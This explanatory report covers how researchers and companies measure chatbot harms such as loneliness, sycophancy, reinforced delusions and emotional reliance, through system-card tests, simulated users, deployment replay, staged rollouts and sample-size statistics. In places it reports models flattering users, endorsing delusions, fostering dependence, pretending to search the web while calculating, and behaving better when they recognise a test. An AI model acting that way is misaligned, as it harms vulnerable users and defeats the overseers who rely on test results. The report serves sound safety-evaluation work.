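Heavy users could be worse off than other users even if chatbots harm nobody. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 200 are lonely. Suppose 30% of the lonely users and 10% of the others use the chatbot heavily, because lonely people have more empty evenings. That makes 60 lonely heavy users and 80 others, so 43% of heavy users are lonely. Of the remaining 860 users, 140 are lonely, or 16%. Heavy users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, although the chatbot has had no effect on anyone.

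*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but the answer may depend on the questionnaire. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted later loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but they found no significant effect in the other direction. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the effect runs both ways.

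In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed deeply engaged had lower wellbeing, and less time spent with others in person accounted for most of the link. But the researchers measured that time and wellbeing in the same survey, so it is unclear which changed first. A divorce or job loss could also have led to more chatting, less company and lower wellbeing.

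Random assignment removes this problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. A browser extension blocked the services. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations and increased in-person contact with other people. Some participants said they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, measuring only emotional conversations would miss this effect.

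People who had spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from stopping, though those who had held an account for longer did. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that the heaviest users suffer most. Zhao and colleagues found no effect on mood or general wellbeing. Participants knew which group they were in, and more of the two-week group finished the study (86% against 74%), perhaps because they stood to earn much more.

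Overall, the evidence suggests that lonely people use chatbots more, and that ordinary use probably makes people slightly lonelier on average. Researchers have not settled how several hours of use a day affects vulnerable people, and no ethical trial could assign them to use chatbots that much.

A company can partly avoid the question of whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more by running an A/B test. Random assignment spreads lonely people roughly evenly between the old version and the new one, so a difference between the whole groups reflects the update. Comparing only the heavy users in each group could mislead, because the new version may have changed who became a heavy user.

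### How satisfaction and retention can mislead

Retention is the share of users who come back within a given period. Retention and satisfaction are quick and cheap to measure, and a rise in either usually looks like good news, as it did to OpenAI with HH. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return, but they became less willing to repair their relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a separate test in which 54.6% of 500 participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot. They were no more likely than the other participants to say that the chatbot they chose gave the most useful advice.

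Satisfaction and retention can also diverge over time. Kirk and colleagues found that people came to enjoy a warm chatbot less even as they wanted its company more. A test in the first week would therefore overstate how much people will like the update later, and steady retention in the fourth week could mean that they are returning to something they enjoy less.

A third distortion comes from users leaving. Suppose 90 users rate a chatbot 8 out of 10, and another 10, whom it has badly upset, rate it 2. The average is 7.4. If those 10 quit, the average rises to 8, although the chatbot hasn't improved. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using the service, and a survey inside the app would not have reached them.

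Lower retention doesn't prove that an update is safe. A man who uses the chatbot every night may start sending fewer messages because it encouraged him to see a friend, or because it responded coldly when he needed support. Staff can distinguish these cases only if they also measure what happens to people like him.

### Measures for one update

A company that wants to make its default model warmer would need at least one measure of the model's replies, to catch obvious faults early, and at least one measure of outcomes for users, to check that the reply measures mean what staff think they mean. It should report results for the worst-affected users separately from the average. It should also choose the questionnaires, the comparison and the size of change that would cause concern before seeing any results. Folk and Dunn's two measures of loneliness pointed in different directions, and a team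 under pressure to launch could easily pick the more convenient one if it chose afterwards.

| Measure | What it captures | How fast it responds | How it can mislead for a warmer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test replies that endorse harmful or unfair actions | Sycophancy in the model | Hours, before any user sees the update | The test may leave out long conversations, or the user may ignore the advice |
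| Share of users whose messages show distress or dependence | What people reveal in the chat | Days | Warmth may encourage people to confide more, so the count rises without more distress |
| Thumbs-up rate | Immediate pleasure | Hours to days | Flattery raises it, and early enthusiasm may fade |
| Retention and hours of use | Habit, usefulness and dependence, mixed together | Days to weeks | A rise may reflect dependence, and a fall may reflect better advice or worse support |
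| Sadness when a conversation ends, from a weekly questionnaire | Attachment to the chatbot | One to four weeks | Attachment isn't always harmful, and the most affected users may not answer |
| Time spent with other people | Whether the chatbot displaces human company | Weeks | It can stay the same while people enjoy that company less |
| Score on a loneliness questionnaire | How isolated people feel | Weeks to months | The average can hide severe harm to a few, and another questionnaire may give a different answer |
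| Hospital admissions and suicide attempts | The most serious outcomes | Months, with further delay before the company learns of them | Cases are rare and have many causes, and most never reach the company |

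## Testing an update before users see it

Before a release, a company can measure only how the new version replies. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test in April 2025, but the company has since published test results for delusions, emotional reliance and self-harm. Most appear in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

The company relies on four main methods:

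| Method | What goes in | Who grades | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of hard conversations | Difficult chats in which earlier models did badly | A grading model | Known faults that have come back | Faults nobody has looked for |
| Simulated users | A model that plays a vulnerable person | A grading model, reply by reply | Replies that get worse as a chat goes on | Anything real people do that the simulator doesn't |
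| Replay of past conversations | A random sample of recent chats | A grading model | How common a fault will be | Very rare faults and slow changes in users |
| Hands-on testing | Replies and chats that people read or try out themselves | Clinicians and other experts | Faults that nobody has defined yet | Rare faults, because people can read only so much |

### Fixed sets of hard conversations

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, staff write detailed guides that define good and bad replies, and outside mental health experts review the definitions. Staff then assemble difficult conversations, based on real use, in which existing models did not reply well. Most are very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, so the new version has to break from a pattern of bad replies.

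Suppose the man who sees messages in license plates has spent 30 messages decoding plates with an earlier model, and now asks what tomorrow's plates will say. The new version writes only the next reply. A grading model checks whether that reply breaks OpenAI's policy. The score, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that pass, so 0.9 means one reply in ten broke the policy.

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for the model before and after the update. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks after the first addendum, gives new scores for the same two versions. The mental health test covers signs of delusions, mania or psychosis (a loss of contact with reality).

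| Test | System card | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | October 2025 | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Mental health | November 2025 | 0.251 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | October 2025 | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Emotional reliance | November 2025 | 0.688 | 0.986 |

In the November figures, the failure rate fell from 75% to 6% for mental health and from 31% to 1% for emotional reliance. An improvement that large is hard to dismiss. But the August version's reliance score rose by 18 points between the two cards although the model was the same, so the test or its grading must have changed. Comparing a new version with a score from an old card could mean mistaking such a change for progress. A fair comparison requires running both versions on the same test, as OpenAI does within each card.

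OpenAI uses its guides both to train the model and to measure it, so a high score partly shows that the model has learned those rules. It is weaker evidence of how the model handles situations the guides leave out. A curt refusal can also pass, because the grader checks only for forbidden content. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues compare a chatbot that abruptly ends a difficult conversation to a psychotherapist who walks out of the room.

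Small differences in score need more careful interpretation. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, scored 0.883 for mental health, 6 points below the October version. OpenAI did not say how many test conversations it used. With 100 conversations per version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points, so chance could explain the gap. With 500, the margin would be about 3.5 points, and the decline would probably be real.

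Tests can also miss changes when scores are near the ceiling. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared results on OpenAI's hard tests with its models' behavior in real use. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had perfect scores on the test for extremist content, but the rate of replies with such content in real use rose from 0.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The lower figure is based on very few cases.

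### When the grader is wrong

A grading model makes two kinds of mistake: it overlooks bad replies and it flags harmless ones. The share of replies that it flags is therefore:

share flagged = (share bad × detection rate) + (share fine × false alarm rate)

Suppose a grader detects 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. On a hard test where 30% of replies are bad, it flags 30.5% of all replies (27% correctly and 3.5% wrongly), which is very close to the true rate. In ordinary conversations, where perhaps 10 replies in 100,000 are bad, the same grader would flag about 5,000, nearly all of them harmless.

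Even a far better grader can make a change look smaller than it is. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it would flag about 19 replies per 100,000, of which 9 would be bad and 10 harmless. If an update doubled the number of bad replies, it would flag about 28, an increase of 47% instead of 100%.

Reading the responses marked as failures is the simplest safeguard against a misleading test score. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model scored 0.868 on the hate test, down from its predecessor's 0.943. Staff investigated and found that the supposed failures came from requests to translate hateful text, which the policy allows.

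Staff can also have clinicians label a sample of replies, use it to estimate the grader's error rates and correct the measured share of bad replies. If the grader flags 12% of replies, detects 80% of bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the true share is about (12 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 9.3%. Staff have to make this correction separately for each version, because the grader may make more errors on replies from a warmer model than from a cooler one.

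### Simulated users

A fixed conversation ends after one new reply, so it can't show where the new version would have led the user. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI had a model play the user, for example someone in a manic episode, and respond to each of the chatbot's replies. These simulated users were designed to be realistic but also to try to draw out bad replies. The grader checks every reply, and the score is the share of replies that comply with the policy. OpenAI explained that scores on its earlier tests had reached their ceiling in some areas.

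A simpler approach is to write the user's messages in advance. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) took 18 reported cases of severe harm, including suicide, psychosis and anorexia, and had GPT-5 turn them into 2,160 scenarios by varying the person's age, gender, income and circumstances. The user's messages in each scenario followed the stages clinicians use to describe how the condition worsens. Four models replied, and a grader judged that 37% of the rated replies made further harm more likely.

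Since the simulated person's messages were fixed, the person got worse however well the chatbot responded. The grader, GPT-5-mini, was given a description of the scenario but not the earlier messages. The team left those out so that each reply would be rated independently, but this hides some of the danger. For example, whether "That sounds like a good plan" is harmless or alarming depends on the plan, which may appear only in an earlier message.

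OpenAI's simulated users react, and its results show how much scores can move between updates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT's everyday models, includes these:

| Test with simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | The same model after its June update | Sol (GPT-5.6) | Luna (GPT-5.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
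| Emotional reliance | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

The mental health scores are already close to the maximum. The self-harm score improved a lot with the June update, then fell by about half of that gain with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called this drop statistically significant.

Scores per reply can make such a regression look smaller than it is. Between June and August, the share of bad replies on the self-harm test tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. If a conversation has 20 replies and each fails independently, the chance of at least one bad reply is 49% for the June version (1 − 0.967²⁰) and 88% for Sol, the August version (1 − 0.901²⁰). Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures too high. A company could remove the need for this estimate by also publishing the share of conversations with at least one bad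 reply.

OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in its live experiment, and said it would investigate why this differed from the results with simulated users. The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult, or the bad replies may have been too rare for the live experiment to detect.

### Replaying real conversations

Neither hard conversations nor adversarial users can tell a company how often a fault will occur in practice. For that, OpenAI has developed deployment simulation, which works as follows:

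1. Staff draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Software removes identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new version writes the next reply.
4. A grading model labels the replies. The share with a given fault is the forecast.
5. After release, staff grade a sample of real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

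*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested a method for forecasting how often a model will behave badly after release. The test used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 and covered 20 kinds of bad behavior. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21.

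Often a company mainly wants to know whether a fault will become more or less common. For the 13 cases in which a rate changed by at least half and a comparison was possible, replay predicted the right direction 12 times and the hard conversations only 7 times. Three of the hard tests' six misses were ties on the extremism test, whose score never moved. None of the 13 cases involved self-harm, delusions or emotional reliance, however, and for those the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive:

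| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three rows, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the replay forecast. Across all 20 categories, Williams and colleagues found that replay had no overall advantage over that assumption, although it usually did better where rates changed a lot. They had revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the results.

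Chance may explain the error for delusions. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so a rate of 3.5 per 100,000 means about seven cases. Chance can't explain the error for emotional reliance, because the sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would contain more than 200 cases. The forecast for emotional reliance was slightly below GPT-5.2's actual rate, but the rate rose by a factor of 2.5.

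Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can reduce. Replay may also miss emotional reliance that a new version encourages gradually, because it tests only one reply in a conversation shaped by an older model. This is only a guess, since simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the estimates in the team's early experiments.

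OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) shows how the company now uses the method. Staff replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, and compared the result with a replay by GPT-5.5 itself. They forecast that bad replies in the mental health category would fall by roughly 40%, from about 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm in each category and didn't correct for testing many categories, so chance alone would produce about one "significant" change in every ten.

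The card gives a median error of only 1.2 for harmful content. OpenAI calculated this by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with the model's real replies. The figure therefore measures how closely the software reproduces the live product, not the error of a forecast, and it leaves out any change in how people behave once they have a new model. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the software too much. The factor of 1.5 is therefore still the better guide to how wrong a forecast may be.

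Another advantage of replay is that models rarely recognize it as a test. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, but nearly all conversations from conventional tests of coding, mathematics and misbehavior.

But Williams and colleagues' sample excludes Temporary Chats, which people may prefer for subjects they don't want on record, and chats with attached files. OpenAI also warns that the method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent ten messages each, a fault at that rate would occur 60,000 times a week.

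### Why scores on hard cases are not rates in use

OpenAI repeats in its cards that error rates on its hard tests don't represent average use. The improvement from one model to the next can also differ between the two, as the mental health results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show. With simulated users, the share of bad replies fell by 95%, from 18% to 0.9%, while the replay of ordinary conversations suggested a reduction of about 40%.

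Both results can be right, because a rate in use depends on how common each kind of conversation is:

rate in use = (share of hard chats × failure rate there) + (share of other chats × failure rate there)

In an invented example, one chat in 10,000 is hard, and the old version fails in 75% of hard chats and 0.01% of the rest. That gives 7.5 + 10 = 17.5 failures per 100,000 chats. An update lowers the failure rate in hard chats to 6% and changes nothing else. Total failures fall by only 39%, to 0.6 + 10 = 10.6 per 100,000 chats, even though failures in hard chats fall by 92%.

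Hard cases may deserve extra weight even if they are rare, because the people in them are often in the greatest danger. A company needs to test a model on hard cases to see whether it fails those people, and on a representative sample of cases to estimate how many people it will fail overall.

### Clinicians and other hands-on testers

Experts can notice faults that are missing from the written definitions grading models apply, as the Model Behavior team did when it found that HH felt off. For the October 2025 update, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that outside experts reviewed over 1,800 replies and that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. The automated scores improved far more, but they came from comparing two versions of GPT-5, so the results don't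 contradict each other.

Clinicians can also judge qualities that a pass mark doesn't measure, such as whether a reply would calm a frightened person or make them feel dismissed. But they can read only a limited number of replies, so they may miss rare faults. If one reply in 1,000 contained a certain fault, a random sample of 1,800 replies would have about a one-in-six chance of containing no example. Experts also disagree, as the survey by Ye and colleagues showed for sycophancy, so a single reviewer's approval is weak evidence. It helps to have at least two people rate each reply without knowing which version wrote it.

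### DelusionEval and the effect of long conversations

Companies choose their own test cases, and outsiders rarely have access to the private conversations they would need to build better ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, such as delusional thinking. At each of the user's messages, the model under test receives the real conversation so far and writes its own reply. The next test returns to the original transcript, so one bad reply doesn't affect later ones. GPT-5.1 then grades the replies for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic feelings or discouraging self-harm.

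Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviors in 32% of the relevant replies, its successor GPT-4o in 50%, and the much later GPT-5.4 in 16%. Larger models were not reliably better either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (64% against 56%), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 acted as a friend or partner about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27% against 14%).

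A single overall score would have been misleading. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, was the least sycophantic and rarely endorsed delusions, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the relevant replies, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

Longer conversations made several behaviors worse. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. Part of such an effect could come from the model imitating bad replies in the transcript, but after adjusting for this, the researchers still found that every 100 additional messages raised the rate of delusional behaviors by about 4 percentage points. They found no clear effect on sycophancy. A company that tests only short excerpts will therefore underestimate some harms.

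The test has its own weaknesses. The grader matched human labels 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, which indicates only moderate agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). Eighteen people can't represent all vulnerable users, and the replay leaves out ChatGPT's memory and system prompt. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviors in 50% of replies in the test, compared with 86% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. Some of that drop is expected, because the team had picked excerpts in which the original model behaved badly. The rest may mean that the live product behaved worse than the bare model. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

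### Judging the whole conversation

Two chatbots could each give three bad replies out of 12 to a user with a delusion. One makes its mistakes early and then helps the user to doubt the delusion. The other starts well, but its last three replies all support it. Both average 0.75 per reply, yet most clinicians would worry much more about the second conversation. Testing only the final reply would detect this difference but miss a chatbot that supports a delusion for ten replies and then ends with a crisis line number.

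Morrin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to assess each conversation as a whole and report when a risky reply first appears, whether the chatbot corrects itself and whether the user's certainty grows. They note that many multi-turn tests stop after five exchanges, while harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They propose keeping the short tests, which take few resources, but regularly checking them against long ones.

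Some existing tests cover part of this. Psychosis-bench sends the chatbot 12 scripted messages from a user with a delusion and scores each reply on whether it confirms the delusion, enables harm or offers help. SIM-VAIL is an automated audit that pairs each of five vulnerabilities, including depression, mania and insecure attachment, with each of six things the user may want from the chatbot, such as agreement or encouragement to take a risk. Each of the 30 resulting scenarios runs for up to ten turns, and the audit tracks how the risk changes from turn to turn.

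Morrin and colleagues also argue that nobody can tell a person's state of mind from a transcript. Two people may write the same sentence while one is calm and the other is close to a crisis, and some of the patients at highest risk say very little. The researchers suggest asking volunteers after short conversations how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to keep talking. Testers could then link the quality of replies to effects on people, which none of OpenAI's four methods measures directly.

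### What companies publish

Published tests also differ most visibly in conversation length. In October 2025, OpenAI showed how GPT-5 performed on suicide and self-harm as conversations grew to 40 turns. The August version got worse as messages accumulated, while the October version stayed more stable. In December 2025, Anthropic published results on the same subject from conversations of apparently 15 turns, but gave only overall rates of appropriate replies. According to Morrin and colleagues, Anthropic did not break the results down by turn, so readers could not tell whether Claude's replies got worse as conversations went on.

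Identical scores from two companies wouldn't mean the same thing, because each company writes its own policy and chooses its own conversations and grader. An outside test such as DelusionEval tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others on the same material. But Moore and colleagues advise against using its results to rank the companies, because the models came out at different times.

One company's results are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI listed its fixed tests for mental health and emotional reliance in November 2025, but the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards cover those subjects with simulated users instead. The August 2026 card added separate tests for users under 18, with stricter rules on emotional reliance and eating disorders. Both new models scored about 0.81 on the eating disorder test, up from 0.64 for the June version, but roughly one reply in five still broke the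 rules.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) replaces "not_unsafe" with a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its replies. It also adds self-harm conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, and measures how often the model refuses harmless requests, which makes it harder for a model to look safe by refusing to talk. These tests are better than those of October 2025, but each change means that new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. OpenAI advises readers to compare scores only within the same table, so nobody outside the company can track emotional reliance on a single scale from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

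## Releasing in stages, and how many users it takes to see a rare harm

Offline tests can't show what a new version does to the people who use it. A staged rollout gives the company a chance to find out while only some users have it. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its chatbot more flattering, went from the first users to everyone in two days. A slower rollout would have helped only if staff had been measuring something that flattery makes worse.

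### The stages

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system from the ride-hailing company Uber. In its example, a new feature reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users over five days. Until the last step, a random group of the same size keeps the old version for comparison. The system compares the two groups continuously and alerts the developers if an important measure gets worse. The developers or the system can then withdraw the feature.

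Comparing everyone who has the new version with everyone who doesn't can mislead, because the shares change during the rollout and so does users' behavior. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 shows signs of distress on a weekday and 2 in 1,000 on a Saturday, whichever version they have. On Friday 1% of users have the new version, and on Saturday 50% do. Over both days combined, the rate is 1.98 per 1,000 for the new version and 1.34 for the old one. The new version looks almost 50% worse only because most of its data come from Saturday. Using groups of equal size at every stage prevents this error, which is a case of Simpson's paradox.

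At LinkedIn, Xu, Duan and Huang (*SQR*, 2018) use the early steps of a release only to limit damage. They do their main measuring when 50% of users have the new version, and advise staying at that step for at least a week. An even split gives the most precise comparison. With 1% of users on the new version and 99% on the old one, the margin of error is about five times as wide. A chatbot with more than a billion users doesn't need to reach 50%, since 1% of them is over 10 million people. Its owner can do most of the measuring while 98% of users are still outside the test.

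A cautious plan for such a chatbot might look like this:

| Stage | Who gets the new version | Comparison group | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | A few thousand people who opted in | None | Testers report a serious fault |
| Small random share | 0.1%, then 1% | A random group of equal size | A harm measure rises, or the data can't yet rule out an unacceptable rise |
| Larger random share | 5%, then 20% | A random group of equal size | The same, also for vulnerable groups |
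| Nearly everyone | 99% | 1% who keep the old version for some months | A slow harm appears |

Testing with volunteers corresponds to the "alpha" phase that OpenAI promised after April 2025. Volunteers can describe what bothers them, which an A/B test can't record. But people who sign up to try unfinished software are probably more enthusiastic and more technical than most users, so their reports are a poor basis for estimating how common a harm will be.

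### Deciding in advance what would stop the rollout

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the written rule that the music service Spotify uses to recommend whether to release a change. The rule distinguishes success metrics, which the team hopes to improve, from guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set margin. Spotify monitors all of them for declines, including the success metrics. It also checks the experiment itself, for example whether the groups are the intended sizes. For a chatbot, the share of users who show signs of emotional reliance would be an obvious guardrail metric.

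In a guardrail test, the company assumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin and needs enough data to rule that out. In an ordinary test, it assumes that the two versions are equally safe unless the data show otherwise, so almost any update will pass if the test has too few users.

Suppose a company will tolerate a rise in emotional reliance from 0.15% of users to just under 0.18%, and it measures 0.15% both in the group using the old version and in the group using the new one. With 20,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.08 percentage points. The true rate with the new version could be as high as 0.23%, so the update fails even though the measured rates are the same. With 300,000 people in each group, the margin of error is 0.02 points, and the update passes.

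Using several guardrails also raises the chance of blocking a harmless update. A harmless update with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore make each test precise enough that a harmless update is likely to pass them all, which requires more users.

LinkedIn's rules are a poor model for chatbot updates. If its software can't reach a decision within seven days, it assumes there is no effect and recommends the next step. In the early stages, LinkedIn accepts a 20% risk of expanding a feature that is worse than it tolerates, but only a 1% risk of holding back an acceptable one. Xu and colleagues are comfortable with this because LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. A chatbot company can't spot a reinforced delusion as quickly as a broken web page, so it has good reason to prefer the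 opposite balance and to wait when a result is undecided.

### What it means when no case appears

Suppose 10,000 people try a new version and none of them has a psychotic episode that the chatbot made worse. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no case among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

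This is the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use it too. For 10,000 users, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, so the limit would be 270,000 cases. With the current 1.2 billion users, it would be 360,000. The true number may be zero, but a test on 10,000 users can't establish that.

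The rule assumes that the company notices every case. If a classifier detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. The limit is also much higher for small groups. If 200 of the 10,000 users have had a psychotic episode before, seeing no cases among them shows only that their rate is probably below 3 in 200, or 1.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many people they studied and for how long.

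### How many users a comparison needs

Signs of distress appear with every version, so a company usually needs to know whether they have become more common. The number of users it needs in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of users affected under the old version and p₂ the share under the new one. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in either direction. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

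Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. To detect a rise to 0.18%, the company would need about 287,000 people in each group (7.85 × 0.0032945 / 0.0003²). The table lists the results for other rates.

| Old version | New version | Users needed in each group | Expected cases, old and new |
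|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.30% | 16,000 | 23 and 47 |
| 0.15% | 0.18% | 287,000 | 431 and 517 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | 24 and 47 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 in 100,000 | 43 million | 432 and 518 |

The last column shows that it takes roughly 70 cases in total to detect a doubling and roughly 950 to detect a rise of a fifth, and these numbers stay about the same however rare the harm is. The company needs enough users to produce that many cases, so if a harm is ten times rarer, the test has to be ten times larger.

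With 20,000 people in each group, as in this report's first example, a test suited to so few cases would detect a doubling in the rate of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 only about one time in 20.

These numbers also depend on perfect measurement. Suppose a classifier finds every case but wrongly flags one user in 10,000. When the true rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000, the flagged rate rises only from about 11 to 12 per 100,000, and the company needs 18 million users in each group to detect the increase, instead of 2.35 million. Reviewers could check the flagged conversations and discard false alarms, if privacy rules allow it and they don't know which version each user had.

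OpenAI measured undesired replies to people in distress during its A/B tests of GPT-5.1. It noted in the model's system card that such replies are extremely rare and the tests relatively small, so "these online measurements have wide error bars". GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly better than its predecessor on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI was highly confident that emotional reliance had improved for GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons for longer. The company released both versions and kept measuring.

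OpenAI deserves credit for stating the uncertainty, but the size of its tests was partly a choice. A group of 2.35 million is about 0.2% of ChatGPT's current weekly users. A company with 2 million users can't test on a group that large, so it must rely more on offline tests or on milder signs that occur more often.

Later statements have been less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that staff "did not observe an increase" in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during online experimentation. The card gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error, so readers can't tell whether the experiment would have detected a doubling of such replies.

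### Why daily checks cause false alarms

Staff should check the results every day during a rollout, because waiting could leave people exposed to a harmful version. But the usual 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single check. The measured difference between two equally safe versions fluctuates as data arrive, and each extra check is another chance to find it large enough to cause a false alarm.

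Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the risk grows and how strict each check has to be to keep the total risk at 5%:

| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm | Threshold per check that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Someone who checks daily for 20 days and stops at the first "significant" result will raise a false alarm about roughly one in four updates that are just as safe as the current version. False alarms delay releases, and a team that has seen several may start to ignore real ones. Repeated checks can also let a harmful update through if managers release it on the first day it looks better.

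Pocock's correction works only if staff decide the number of checks beforehand. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes a sequential test that lets staff check the data as often as they like and stop whenever they want. After each new batch of data, software calculates how many times more likely the data are if there is a real difference than if there is none, averaged over a range of plausible differences. Staff stop the test if this ratio reaches 20.

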